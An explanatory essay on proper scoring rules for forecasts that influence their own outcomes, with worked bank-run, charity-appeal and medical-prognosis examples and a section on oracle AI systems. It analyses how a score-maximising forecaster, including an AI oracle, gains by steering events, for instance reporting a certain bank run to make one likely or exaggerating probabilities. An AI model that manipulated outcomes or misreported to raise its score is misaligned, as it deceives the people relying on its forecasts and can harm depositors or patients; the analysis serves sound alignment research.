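# Proper scoring rules and honest forecasting when forecasts influence their outcomes

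## Scoring rules and forecasts that change what they forecast

A performative forecast is a forecast that changes the probability of what it forecasts. For example, if a navigation service predicts light traffic on a road, drivers switch to that road and traffic gets heavier, which makes the forecast less likely to come true. Inflation forecasts tend to help make themselves true, because firms that expect prices to rise raise their own prices.

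Suppose someone pays a forecaster according to how accurate the forecast turns out to be. Which number should the forecaster report, and which number earns the most? The theory of proper scoring rules gives a complete answer when the forecast doesn't affect the event. That answer fails for traffic and inflation, which forecasts can influence, and how it fails depends on how the payment works.

### Paying for an honest probability

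A scoring rule is a formula that turns a reported probability and an outcome into a grade or a payment. The computer scientist John McCarthy studied such formulas in his 1956 paper "Measures of the value of information". McCarthy (1981) recalled the set-up in a letter to the economist Martin Shubik. A client pays a weatherman based on the probabilities he assigned to different kinds of weather and the weather that followed. The client's first problem is to choose payments that lead the weatherman to state the probabilities he believes.

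The principal is the person who asks for the forecast and sets the payments. Let q be the probability the forecaster believes, p the probability it reports, and S(p, q) its expected score. A scoring rule is proper if S(q, q) ≥ S(p, q) for every p and q, meaning no report has a higher expected score than the forecaster's true belief. It is strictly proper if every other report has a lower one. The distinction matters because a flat fee is also proper, even though it pays as much for a random number as for an honest report. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace the word "proper" to a 1968 paper by Winkler and Murphy and the idea to at least 1952.

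The best-known strictly proper rule is the Brier loss, the squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower loss is better. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability of rain is 0.7. If she reports 0.7, she loses 0.3² = 0.09 when it rains and 0.7² = 0.49 when it stays dry, so her expected loss is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she reports 0.9 to sound more decisive, her expected loss rises to 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. It is also 0.25 if she reports 0.5 to be cautious.

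The squaring matters here. If the principal instead penalized the absolute difference between report and outcome, the honest report of 0.7 would have an expected loss of 0.42, while a report of 1 would have an expected loss of only 0.3. The forecaster would do best to claim certainty she does not have.

The other standard example is the logarithmic rule, under which the score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to whatever happened. Unlike with the Brier loss, higher is better. The honest report of 0.7 scores −0.61 on average, and the exaggerated 0.9 scores −0.76. The logarithmic rule penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. A forecaster who gives probability 0 to something that then happens scores minus infinity, whereas the Brier loss never exceeds 1.

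An oracle AI is an AI system that only answers questions or makes forecasts. Some safety researchers favour this design because such a system would not pursue goals in the world by itself. Its designers would want it to report what it believes, which proper scoring rules reward. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) note in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that developers already train large language models to minimise the negative of the logarithmic score.

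### Error and unpredictability

The rain example has a structure that a little algebra brings out. If the event has probability q and the forecaster reports p, the expected Brier loss is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p².

Multiplying out gives q − 2pq + p², because the two terms in p²q cancel. Adding and subtracting q² then gives

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The term (p − q)² is the error, which measures how far the report is from the true probability. The term q(1 − q) is the unpredictability of the event, the loss that remains even when a forecaster reports the exact probability. When the forecaster reported 0.9 for a 0.7 chance of rain, her loss of 0.25 consisted of 0.04 of error and 0.21 of unpredictability.

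An ordinary forecaster controls only the error. No report makes the weather any easier to predict, so the unpredictability is a fixed charge, and the best she can do is to bring the error to zero by telling the truth. Statisticians do worry about the fixed charge when they compare forecasters. Gneiting and Raftery warn that some places and seasons have more predictable weather than others, so a better score may reflect an easier climate and no greater skill. Meteorologists try to correct for this with "skill scores", which measure a forecaster against a reference such as the historical average for the date. (These corrected scores are generally improper, even when the rule underneath them is proper.)

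A performative forecaster controls both terms, since its report moves q. Suppose a forecaster can choose between two accurate reports: after a report of 0.7 the event has probability 0.7, and after a report of 0.9 it has probability 0.9. The error is zero either way, but the expected loss is 0.21 in the first case and 0.09 in the second, so the Brier rule rewards the forecaster for making the event more predictable. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) calls it learning when a predictor achieves a low loss by fitting the world as it is, and steering when it does so by pushing the world towards something easier to fit. The final score does not show which of these happened.

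Would a different proper rule avoid the problem? The general theory shows how little room there is. Let G(q) = S(q, q) be the score that an honest forecaster expects when the probability is q. For any fixed report, the expected score is an average of two payments with weights q and 1 − q, so its graph against q is a straight line. If the rule is proper, the honest score at each q is the height of the highest of these lines, and the upper edge of a family of straight lines always curves upwards. So G is convex. The converse holds as well: Gneiting and Raftery prove that (apart from technicalities about infinite scores) a rule is proper exactly when it has the form

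S(p, q) = G(p) + g(p)(q − p)

for some convex function G, where g(p) is the slope of a line that touches G at p and nowhere rises above it. The rule is strictly proper exactly when G is strictly convex, meaning that its graph has no straight stretches.

In this picture, a forecaster who reports p picks the line that touches the curve at p. If the true probability is q, the forecaster's expected score S(p, q) is the height of that line at q, which is less than the curve's height G(q) unless p = q. The shortfall G(q) − S(p, q) is the general version of the error. It is (p − q)² for the Brier rule and the Kullback–Leibler divergence for the logarithmic rule. G(q) takes the place of the unpredictability term.

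| True probability q | Honest expected Brier loss | Honest expected logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.69 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | −0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | −0.33 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | −0.06 |

Under both rules, an honest forecaster's expected score is highest when the event's probability is 0 or 1, and it is the same at 0.1 as at 0.9. A principal can change this pattern by adding a bonus that depends only on the outcome, which leaves a proper rule proper. With a bonus of 1 whenever the event happens, the expected Brier score (counted as a reward) for honestly reporting a probability q becomes q², which rises from 0 to 1 as q does. But the principal cannot make the expected score equal at every probability, because a strictly proper rule requires it to be a strictly convex function of q, and a constant function is not strictly convex. Every strictly proper rule therefore gives honest forecasters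 higher expected scores at some probabilities than at others, and the highest is always at 0 or 1.

None of this matters if q does not change with the forecast. McCarthy saw that the theory needed this condition, and in his 1956 paper he explicitly assumed that neither the forecaster nor the client can influence the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) quotes the assumption and observes that most work on scoring rules relies on it. The assumption is hard to fault for a weather forecaster but plainly false for a central bank that forecasts inflation.

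### What honesty means for a performative forecast

Dropping the assumption requires a description of how the forecast influences the event. The response function f maps each possible report p to f(p), the probability of the event once the forecaster has reported p. For an ordinary forecast, f is constant. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) contains two simple alternatives to a constant f, both of which use p₀ for the probability the event would have if nobody published a forecast.

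In the drift model, the probability moves part of the way from p₀ towards the report p, so f(p) = αp + (1 − α)p₀, with α between 0 and 1. This suits inflation, where α is large if expectations have a strong effect. The reversion model suits an election in which a confident forecast keeps the favourite's supporters at home. Here f(p) = 0.5w + (1 − w)p₀, with w = 4(p − 0.5)², so a report near 0 or 1 moves the probability towards 0.5, and a report of 0.5 has no effect.

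Suppose a candidate would win with probability 0.9 if nobody published a forecast. Publishing 0.9 sets w to 0.64, which lowers the candidate's chance to 0.64 × 0.5 + 0.36 × 0.9, or about 0.64, so the forecast is much too high. If the forecaster publishes 0.78 instead, the chance falls to 0.78, and the forecast remains accurate after people read it.

A report with this property, f(p) = p, is a self-consistent forecast, or a fixed point of f. This is the usual standard of honesty for performative forecasts. Oesterheld and colleagues defend it on practical grounds, arguing that a reader can draw no useful conclusion from a reported probability that may be far from the probability that holds after the report.

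One might object that 0.9 was the honest answer, since it correctly describes the election that would have taken place without the forecast. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, replies that anyone who reads this answer already knows that its premise, the absence of a forecast, is false. The reader wants to know what will happen given that the forecast exists. This seems right for a forecast that people will act on, though it does not show that asking what would happen without the forecast is never worthwhile.

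The score-maximising forecast is the report with the best expected score once its own influence counts, that is, the p that maximises S(p, f(p)). (The research literature calls it "performatively optimal".) Under the Brier rule it is the report that minimises

(p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p)).

Strict properness guarantees only that, when f is constant, the true belief is both the self-consistent forecast and the score-maximising one. When f varies, the two forecasts can differ. A self-consistent forecast brings the error to zero, however unpredictable the event then is, but a forecaster who cares only about the score may accept some error to make the event more predictable.

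### When a self-consistent forecast exists

Economists argued about self-consistent forecasts long before anyone proposed building an oracle AI. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, claimed that economic forecasting was impossible with economic theory and statistics alone. He argued that any forecast with enough authority would change what people did and so invalidate itself.

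The reply came in two papers in 1954. Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, studied prices, and Herbert Simon studied elections in which a forecast can draw voters toward the predicted winner or toward the underdog. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished a private prediction, which nobody else hears, from a public one, which can alter events. They and Simon concluded that a public prediction can still come true if the outcome stays within bounds and depends continuously on the prediction.

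For a single probability, the proof compares the graph of f in the unit square with the diagonal, where f(p) = p. The graph is on or above the diagonal at p = 0, because no probability is below 0, and on or below it at p = 1, because no probability is above 1. A continuous graph must therefore meet the diagonal, and any p where it does is a self-consistent forecast. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem proves the same result for forecasts over several outcomes.

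This refutes the claim that correct public forecasts are impossible in principle, but it is much less help to a forecaster who has to find one. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, stresses that the forecaster in the 1954 argument must know the whole response function, including how far the public will believe the forecast, and may never learn it. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, modeled a whole economy under uncertainty and found that, even when the economy is otherwise well behaved, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it is based on a very narrow class of data.

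Continuity can also fail in simpler ways. In a stylised Covid-19 example from Boeken and colleagues, a forecaster reports the probability of a large wave of infections. If the report is above 1/2, policymakers impose social distancing, which prevents the wave. Otherwise, they do nothing and the wave is certain to come. f(p) is therefore 0 for every report above 1/2 and 1 for every other report. Its graph jumps over the diagonal, so no self-consistent forecast exists, and every possible report is wrong by at least 0.5.

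The example works only if the forecaster knows exactly where the policymakers' threshold lies. If the forecaster instead considers every threshold between 0.49 and 0.51 equally likely, f falls steeply from 1 to 0 across that range. A report of 0.5 is then self-consistent, but it is about as uninformative as a forecast can be.

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, shows that a forecaster can always find accurate predictions efficiently, no matter how the predictions influence the data. His standard of accuracy, taken from work on "outcome indistinguishability", requires predictions to pass a set of statistical tests across many cases but does not require f(p) = p in each one, so the result is consistent with the Covid-19 example. Perdomo also shows that the accurate predictions are often undesirable, since a forecast that comes true because people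 believed it may have made matters worse.

The strength of influence is the most that the true probability can change per unit of change in the report (formally, the Lipschitz constant of f). If this is below 1, there is exactly one self-consistent forecast. There can't be two, because applying f would leave both unchanged and so keep them the same distance apart, whereas an influence below 1 always brings two different reports closer together.

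Because of the same shrinking, we can find a forecast that matches the probability it produces by repeatedly replacing the forecast with the resulting probability. In the drift model with α = 0.5, if inflation would exceed its target with probability 0.4 without a published forecast, a first forecast of 0.9 produces a true probability of 0.65. Publishing 0.65 produces 0.525, and publishing 0.525 produces about 0.46. The sequence approaches 0.4, and the distance to it halves at each step.

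An influence below 1 guarantees a single accurate forecast, but there can also be just one when the influence is 1 or more. In the traffic case, a higher forecast of congestion always leads to less congestion, so the graph of f slopes downwards. A continuous downward-sloping graph crosses the diagonal exactly once, however steep it is. Palacio-Vera contrasts traffic jams, where people do the opposite of what they expect others to do, with bank runs, where they do the same. In a bank run, the graph of f slopes upwards and can cross the diagonal several times if it is steep enough. The forecaster can then choose among several accurate forecasts, which do not all earn the same score.

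## A bank-run forecast with several self-consistent answers

Oesterheld and colleagues give an example with three accurate forecasts. A newspaper publishes an AI system's forecast of whether a certain bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the newspaper publishes a probability p, the probability of a run becomes

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

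The last term is zero only when p is 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, so 10%, 60% and 90% are the only self-consistent forecasts. After a forecast of 30%, for example, the probability of a run is about 25%, and after a forecast of 75% it is about 77%.

The newspaper's forecast affects how depositors react but does not change the bank's finances. Three different forecasts can each be accurate because depositors react strongly. For forecasts near 55%, each extra percentage point in the forecast adds about 1.2 points to the probability of a run, so the strength of influence is above 1.

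### Which accurate forecast earns the most

Suppose for now that the forecaster considers only self-consistent forecasts. These have no error, so their expected Brier loss is just the unpredictability, p(1 − p). This is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for 10%, 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for 60%, and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for 90%. The forecaster will therefore never choose 60%, and is indifferent between 10% and 90%. The choice matters a great deal to the depositors, because the bank will probably survive if the forecast is 10% and fail if it is 90%.

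The forecasts of 10% and 90% tie only because they are equally far from 50%. If the highest self-consistent forecast were 95%, its loss would be 0.0475, and the forecaster would do best by publishing it, which would make a run almost certain. The logarithmic rule has the same symmetry and leads to the same choices.

The forecast of 60% would lose under any other strictly proper rule too. A forecaster who reports 60% receives one payment if the run happens and another if it doesn't. Suppose the payment for a run is at least as large as the other. If the probability of a run rose to 90% while the report stayed at 60%, the expected payment would be at least as high as before, because a run pays at least as much and has become more likely. Changing the report to 90% would raise the expected payment further, since under a strictly proper rule it is highest when the forecaster reports the true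 probability. So an accurate forecast of 90% has a higher expected payment than an accurate forecast of 60%. If the payment for no run is larger, the same argument shows that an accurate forecast of 10% has a higher expected payment than one of 60%.

Under the Brier rule, a report of 60% gives a loss of 0.16 if the run happens and 0.36 if it doesn't, so the forecaster is better off with a run. The expected loss is 0.24 when the probability of a run is 60%. If that probability rises to 90%, the expected loss falls to 0.18 with the same report, and to 0.09 if the report also rises to 90%.

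The argument applies to any self-consistent forecast that has another one above it and another below it. On the graph of G, the honest forecaster's expected score, the line that touches the curve at the middle forecast is level or rises in at least one direction. The curve is above that line everywhere else, so G is higher at one or both of the outer forecasts than at the middle one. The best-scoring self-consistent forecast is therefore always the highest or the lowest, as Oesterheld and colleagues observe.

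Which of the two wins depends on the scoring rule. A principal can change the winner by adding a bonus for one outcome, and the rule remains strictly proper. The table shows what happens to the three forecasts when the principal adds a bonus of 1, either for a run or for no run, to the Brier score (the negative of the loss).

| Self-consistent forecast | Expected Brier loss | Expected score with a bonus for a run | Expected score with a bonus for no run |
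|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 60% | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.01 |

With the first bonus, the forecaster does best by publishing 90%, which makes a run likely, while with the second it does best by publishing 10%. The forecaster is otherwise indifferent between the two forecasts, so a much smaller bonus would also determine which one it publishes.

A principal who knows that a run would be bad can choose the second bonus. But a principal who uses one scoring rule for many questions fixes the direction of the incentive in advance, regardless of which outcome is better in each case. If the rule favours high probabilities, the incentive depends on how the question is worded. The forecaster gains by causing a run if the question is "Will there be a run?", but by keeping depositors calm if it is "Will the bank get through the month without a run?"

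So far, the forecaster has had to choose an accurate report. If it can report anything, it can do better than any of the three. After a report of 100%, the probability of a run is

f(1) = 1 − 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.946.

The forecaster loses 1 if the run doesn't happen and nothing if it does, so its expected loss is 0.054, compared with 0.09 for the best accurate forecasts. The report is 5.4 percentage points too high, but it makes the run predictable enough to lower the expected loss overall. At the calm end, the best report is about 3%, with an expected loss of 0.078. A forecaster that cares only about its Brier score is therefore no longer indifferent between the two ends. It will announce that a run is certain, which will make one very likely.

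### Forecasts that events confirm

Even if a principal could restrict the forecaster to accurate reports, this would not protect the depositors. Suppose there are a hundred such banks. If the newspaper forecasts a 90% chance of a run at each, about ninety will suffer runs; if it forecasts 10%, about ten will. Someone comparing the forecasts with the outcomes would find both records equally good, even though the first policy leads to about eighty more runs.

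Oesterheld and colleagues accept that a principal should want more than honesty. They suggest that a principal who can rely on a system to report self-consistent forecasts could try to use it only where there is exactly one such forecast and it is desirable. This advice is sensible but hard to follow, because the principal in their model does not know the response function. Rough knowledge may sometimes be enough, for instance if the principal is confident that few people will act on the forecast. Retraining the system on the results of its own forecasts doesn't remove the problem, because the system can settle at either 10% or 90%, depending on where it starts.

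King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*, ask what is wrong with a self-fulfilling prophecy apart from any bad outcome it produces. They define one roughly as a prediction that comes true because of how someone uses it. A weather forecast can be self-consistent without being a self-fulfilling prophecy, because how people use the forecast does not affect the rain. Bank runs are the classic case in which a prediction comes true only if many people act on it.

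Their answer is that when a prediction makes itself come true, nobody gets a signal that something has gone wrong. They illustrate this with police captains who receive daily computer predictions of where crime will be high. Unknown to anyone, a software bug has made the predictions essentially random. One captain sends extra patrols to the predicted areas. The officers there record more crime than they would have otherwise, so the predictions seem to work. Another uses the predictions only to share out difficult shifts fairly, without changing how many officers patrol each area. At the end of the month, she sees that crime was no higher in the predicted areas than elsewhere and starts to look for the fault. A third keeps officers away from the predicted areas to spare them stress. Officers record less crime there, and she too discovers that the predictions were wrong.

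The first captain treats the recorded crime rate as a fact about the area, when her own patrols affect it. King and Mertens call this a process mistake. They think such mistakes are easier to make when one group produces the predictions and another uses them. The analysts believe they are only predicting, the managers believe they are only responding to a prediction, and neither expects to have to justify the result.

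King and Mertens concede that the first captain perhaps should have thought harder about how police records come about. But in a complicated system, a prediction's influence on the outcome may be far less obvious, and comparing predictions with outcomes may be the only check available. This is often true of machine-learning models, which can find useful patterns without anyone understanding their causes. A control group in which nobody acts on the predictions would expose the influence, but people often want to use a prediction before they have time to run such a study.

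### Predicting death after cardiac arrest

Doctors face this problem when they treat patients who remain in a coma after a cardiac arrest. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* describes Hans, a hypothetical 62-year-old patient. His doctors have restarted his heart, but their tests suggest severe brain damage, and they expect he will never recover a reasonable quality of life. After talking with his family, they withdraw life support and he dies. The decision may well have been right, but if the prognosis was wrong, nobody will find out.

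Unlike the first police captain, Hans's doctors need not be confused about anything. King and Mertens discuss a similar case and point out that everyone involved can fully understand that the prognosis will lead doctors to withdraw treatment, and that the patient will die as a result. Understanding this does not restore the missing evidence, which is missing even if the patient would have died anyway. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* argues that a prediction can prevent doctors from learning even when it changes only how the outcome came about.

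The consequences go beyond the individual patient, because researchers use records of past patients to decide which test results indicate a hopeless case. If a certain result leads doctors to withdraw treatment, patients with that result will die, and the records will show that the result predicts death. Many researchers assume that every patient whose treatment was withdrawn would have done badly, which is safe only if the doctors were always right. Excluding these patients doesn't solve the problem either, because the remaining patients are not representative.

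Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, tried to estimate how much this matters. They studied 2,391 patients from one centre's registry who were unresponsive after resuscitation. Of these, 1,431 died in circumstances that left their chances of recovery unknown. Doctors had withdrawn life support from 867 of them because they expected a poor neurological outcome. The other 564 died of organ failure or another cardiac arrest, and may have received less aggressive treatment because of what their doctors expected. Three or four specialists from an international group of 38 reviewed each of the 1,431 cases, and each independently estimated the probability that the patient would have woken up and left hospital alive if treatment had continued.

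In 913 cases (64%), at least one specialist put the chance of recovery at 1% or more, and in 227 (16%) all of them did. But 1% is a low bar, so these figures are less alarming than they may sound. At least one specialist put the chance at 10% or more in only 203 cases, and all of them did in only 18. The specialists also disagreed widely. Above all, their answers are opinions about something nobody can observe, and they knew that the patients had died, which may have made them more pessimistic. The study gives good reason to doubt that all of these deaths were inevitable, but we cannot work out from it how many of the patients would have lived.

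Better evidence comes from patients whose doctors kept treating them. Goetze, Rémi and colleagues (2026), in *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy*, followed 101 patients at eight German hospitals who were still in a coma three days after their cardiac arrest and had no treatment withdrawn in the first four weeks. A year later, 33 had a good outcome. Doctors had tested the eye reflexes of 29 of these 33 in the first week, and five had shown none, so a single bad sign could be misleading. But none of the patients with two or more bad signs within 14 days had a good outcome.

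This suggests that a prognosis based on several bad signs is usually right, and would be right even if doctors continued treatment. But the sample had only 33 good outcomes, so the true error rate could be several percent even though the study found no errors. The study also left out patients whose treatment ended early. Goetze and colleagues compared 39 such patients with the rest and found that their test results were at least as bad as those of the patients who did poorly. They conclude that self-fulfilling predictions are unlikely to be the main explanation for their findings, but don't rule this out.

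AI systems trained on hospital records could learn the same bias on a larger scale. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* proposes giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, and using cases in which doctors continued treatment despite a poor prognosis. This would leave less data, and Elmer and colleagues warn that the patients in it may not be typical.

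### Models that predict well and harm patients

In the coma example, a prediction may hide its own mistakes. A prediction can also be right about the patients it was tested on and then do harm when doctors use it. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows when this happens. In its main hypothetical example, a medical centre wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer, because the treatment has side effects. The centre builds a model that predicts six-month survival from the tumour's growth rate, and reserves radiotherapy for the patients with the best predicted survival, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre treats the patients who don't benefit and turns away those who would.

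An invented example shows why the model continues to look good. Suppose a centre has until now given radiotherapy to all its patients, half with slow-growing tumours and half with fast-growing ones. Of patients with slow-growing tumours, 60% survive for six months with or without radiotherapy. Of those with fast-growing tumours, 40% survive with it and 20% without it. The model correctly predicts 60% and 40% for the two groups, and the centre decides to treat only patients whose predicted survival is above 50%. Survival among patients with fast-growing tumours then drops to 20%.

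Medical researchers often judge a model by its AUC, which measures how well its predictions separate survivors from patients who die. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen survivor was given a higher predicted chance of survival than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. In this example, the AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.71 after the centre started using the model. The model appears to have improved because twenty more of every hundred patients with fast-growing tumours now die within six months.

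van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a general result for a simple setting. There is one treatment, one outcome, and one yes-or-no feature of the patient, such as fast tumour growth. In the past, doctors treated either everyone or no one, and now they treat only the patients whose predicted probability is above some threshold. If the outcome is a good one, such as survival, and the treatment never makes it less likely, then the AUC will stay the same or rise once doctors use the model. This is what they mean by "self-fulfilling". The model is harmful if it leads doctors to stop giving an effective treatment to one of the groups. The two conditions can hold together, and neither depends on how accurate the model was on past patients.

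A higher AUC can also reflect better care. Only one group's treatment changes in this setting, so a rise means that the two groups' outcomes now differ more. If doctors used to treat no one and now treat the patients with the better prognosis, the AUC rises because those patients do better, whereas if doctors used to treat everyone, it rises because the other patients do worse. A lower AUC can also be misread. If doctors give a new preventive drug to the patients with the highest predicted risk of a heart attack, fewer of them will have one, and the AUC may fall. A hospital that looked only at the AUC might then drop a model that was saving lives.

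Van Amsterdam and colleagues ran simulations over a range of treatment effects to see whether this requires unusual conditions. Harmful models with a rising AUC appeared without extreme effects, and in some cases the AUC rose by more than 0.1. The simulations used a deliberately simple setting and no patient data, so they show that the problem can easily arise, but not how often it does.

A hospital could check calibration instead, by asking whether 40% of the patients given a 40% chance actually survive. The model in the radiotherapy example would fail this check, because only 20% do. Its forecast for fast-growing tumours is therefore not self-consistent, even though the AUC has gone up. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model that is well calibrated before doctors start to use it stays well calibrated only if its use changes no outcomes, for better or worse. Either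 the doctors treat the same patients as before, or they change the treatment only for patients on whom it has no effect.

Updating the model, the usual response to that loss, is dangerous here. If the centre refits it to the new records, the model will predict 20% survival for fast-growing tumours. The centre will go on withholding radiotherapy from these patients, 20% of them will survive, and the new prediction will be perfectly calibrated. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes how a similar rule could outlast the facts that justified it. A hospital might refuse ECMO, a machine that does the work of the lungs, to groups of patients with a predicted survival below 10%. If the technology later improved enough to help these patients, the hospital could not learn this from its records, because none of them would have received the treatment.

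With a small change, the radiotherapy example has more than one self-consistent prediction, as the bank run does. Suppose the centre treats everyone whose predicted survival is above 30%. A prediction of 40% for fast-growing tumours is now self-consistent, because the patients receive radiotherapy and 40% of them survive. A prediction of 20% is also self-consistent, because the patients don't receive radiotherapy and 20% of them survive. The expected Brier loss is 0.24 for the first prediction and 0.16 for the second, so a forecaster that maximised its expected score would prefer the second, even though more patients die under it. An ordinary statistical model does not choose between predictions in this way.

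van Amsterdam and colleagues note that American and European regulators' guidance on monitoring medical AI seems to concentrate on predictive performance. They would rather see hospitals measure what happens to patients. Comparing outcomes before and after a hospital adopts a model is a start, but other changes in care over the same period can distort the comparison. The best test, in their view, is a trial that gives a randomly chosen group of caregivers access to the model and compares their patients' outcomes with those of the other caregivers. Where such a trial isn't feasible, they suggest smaller clinical studies.

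## A single self-consistent answer that is not the best-scoring report

The bank in the earlier example had three self-consistent forecasts, which gave the forecaster a choice. Even when there is only one and the forecaster's influence is weak, a forecaster that maximises its expected score will usually report something else.

### The best report in a linear world

Suppose a website publishes the probability that a charity appeal will reach its target. People prefer to give to appeals that look likely to succeed, so a higher forecast attracts more donations. Let p* be the self-consistent forecast, and suppose that after a report of p the true probability is

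f(p) = p* + α(p − p*).

This is the drift model with p* in place of p₀, and α is the strength of influence. As long as α is below 1, p* is the only self-consistent forecast. For example, if p* = 0.7 and α = 0.25, each extra percentage point in the forecast raises the appeal's chances by a quarter of a point.

An honest report of 0.7 has an expected Brier loss of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. If the website reports 0.8 instead, the true probability rises to 0.725. The report is too high by 0.075, which adds 0.075² ≈ 0.0056 to the loss, but the loss due to uncertainty about the outcome falls from 0.21 to 0.725 × 0.275 ≈ 0.1994. The exaggerated report therefore has an expected loss of 0.205, which is lower than the honest report's.

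No other report does better than 0.8. To see this, let d = p − p* be the amount of exaggeration. The report then differs from the true probability by (1 − α)d, and the expected loss works out as

p*(1 − p*) − α(2p* − 1)d + (1 − 2α)d².

For the appeal this is 0.21 − 0.1d + 0.5d², which is lowest at d = 0.1. In general, if α is below 0.5, the lowest point is where

p − p* = α(2p* − 1) / (2(1 − 2α)),

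provided that this p lies between 0 and 1.

The penalty for inaccuracy is proportional to d², while the gain in predictability is roughly proportional to d. When d is small, d² is much smaller, so a small enough exaggeration always improves the expected score unless p* is exactly 0.5. If p* is below 0.5, the forecaster exaggerates downwards.

The same reasoning applies when α is negative, as in the traffic example, where a higher forecast makes the event less likely. With p* = 0.7 and α = −0.25, the best-scoring report is about 0.67, which raises the true probability to about 0.71. The forecaster still makes the event more predictable, but now by reporting a probability lower than the true one.

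The table shows what happens to the appeal as the website's influence grows. In every row, the honest report is 0.7 and its expected loss is 0.21.

| Strength of influence α | Best report | True probability after it | Gap between the two | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 0.1 | 0.725 | 0.703 | 0.023 | 0.2095 |
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.725 | 0.075 | 0.205 |
| 0.375 | 1 | 0.813 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
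| 0.5 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 0.925 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

At α = 0.375 the best report reaches 1. For slightly stronger influence, the formula gives a number above 1, so the best available report is still 1. Once α passes 0.5, the formula no longer applies because the coefficient of d² becomes negative. The loss curve then bends downwards, so its lowest point is at one end of the range. The forecaster reports 1 if p* is above 0.5 and 0 if it is below.

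The gap between report and truth is largest at intermediate strengths of influence. When α is close to 1, the event's probability nearly matches whatever the forecaster reports, so even a report of 100% is nearly accurate. At α = 0.9, the website reports a 100% chance of success and the appeal succeeds 97% of the time. Someone checking the website's record would find little wrong with it, although the forecast has raised the appeal's chances by 27 percentage points.

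If p* is 0.5 and α is above 0.5, the honest forecast has the highest expected loss of any report. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives a similar example with machine-learning models that change the data they are tested on. In that example, a model can be "stable", meaning that retraining it on the data it produces would not change it, and still have the worst possible loss.

The principal could try to deter exaggeration with fines. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* adds audits to the drift model, with an expected fine that grows with the square of the misreport. In our example, an expected fine of d²/2 lowers the best report from 0.8 to 0.75, and one nine times as large lowers it to 0.71. No finite fine of this kind lowers it to 0.7, because the fine shrinks faster than the misreport. According to the paper, such audits also require some knowledge of the right answer,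 and it is unclear how to fine an algorithm.

### Why other proper rules have the same problem

So far, this could be specific to the Brier loss. To check whether another strictly proper rule would do better, we can use the form that all such rules share, S(p, q) = G(p) + g(p)(q − p), where G is strictly convex and g is its slope. After a report of p, g(p) is the forecaster's score if the event happens minus its score if it does not. This difference is the forecaster's stake in the event. Under the Brier rule, a forecaster who has reported 0.7 loses 0.09 if the appeal succeeds and 0.49 if it fails, so its stake in success is 0.4.

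An ordinary forecaster can't act on this stake, but a performative forecaster can.

Replace q with f(p) and differentiate the expected score with respect to p. Two terms that do not involve influence cancel, and what remains is

g′(p)(f(p) − p) + f′(p)g(p).

The first term rewards the forecaster for moving the report towards the true probability. The second rewards it for pushing the event in the direction that pays better. If the best report is strictly between 0 and 1, the two must add up to zero, which gives

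p − f(p) = f′(p)g(p) / g′(p).

At a self-consistent forecast the left side is zero, so the right side must be zero too. This requires either f′(p) = 0, meaning that small changes in the report have no effect on the event, or g(p) = 0, meaning that the forecaster has no stake in whether the event happens. Under the Brier and logarithmic rules, g(p) is zero only at p = 0.5.

A principal could design a strictly proper rule with zero stake at 0.7, but this would help only if she already knew that 0.7 was the self-consistent forecast, in which case she would not need the forecaster. Nor would it always be enough. Proposition 1 of Oesterheld and colleagues states that, for every strictly proper rule and every p* strictly between 0 and 1, there is a response function with these properties:

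- its strength of influence is below 1, so p* is its only self-consistent forecast;
- some other report has a higher expected score than p*.

The proof starts from an extreme world in which the event always has whatever probability the forecaster reports. Every report is then accurate, and its expected score is G(p). Since G is strictly convex, it is higher at some other point p′ than at p*. If the influence is slightly weaker, so that the true probability moves almost, but not quite, all the way to the report, p* is the only self-consistent forecast. Reporting p′ is no longer accurate, but its expected score has barely changed, so it is still higher than that of p*.

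For example, under the Brier rule with p* = 0.7 and α = 0.95, a report of 0.9 makes the true probability 0.89. The expected loss is then about 0.098, compared with 0.21 for the honest report of 0.7. The argument works even at a point where the stake is zero, because it compares p* with a distant report rather than a nearby one.

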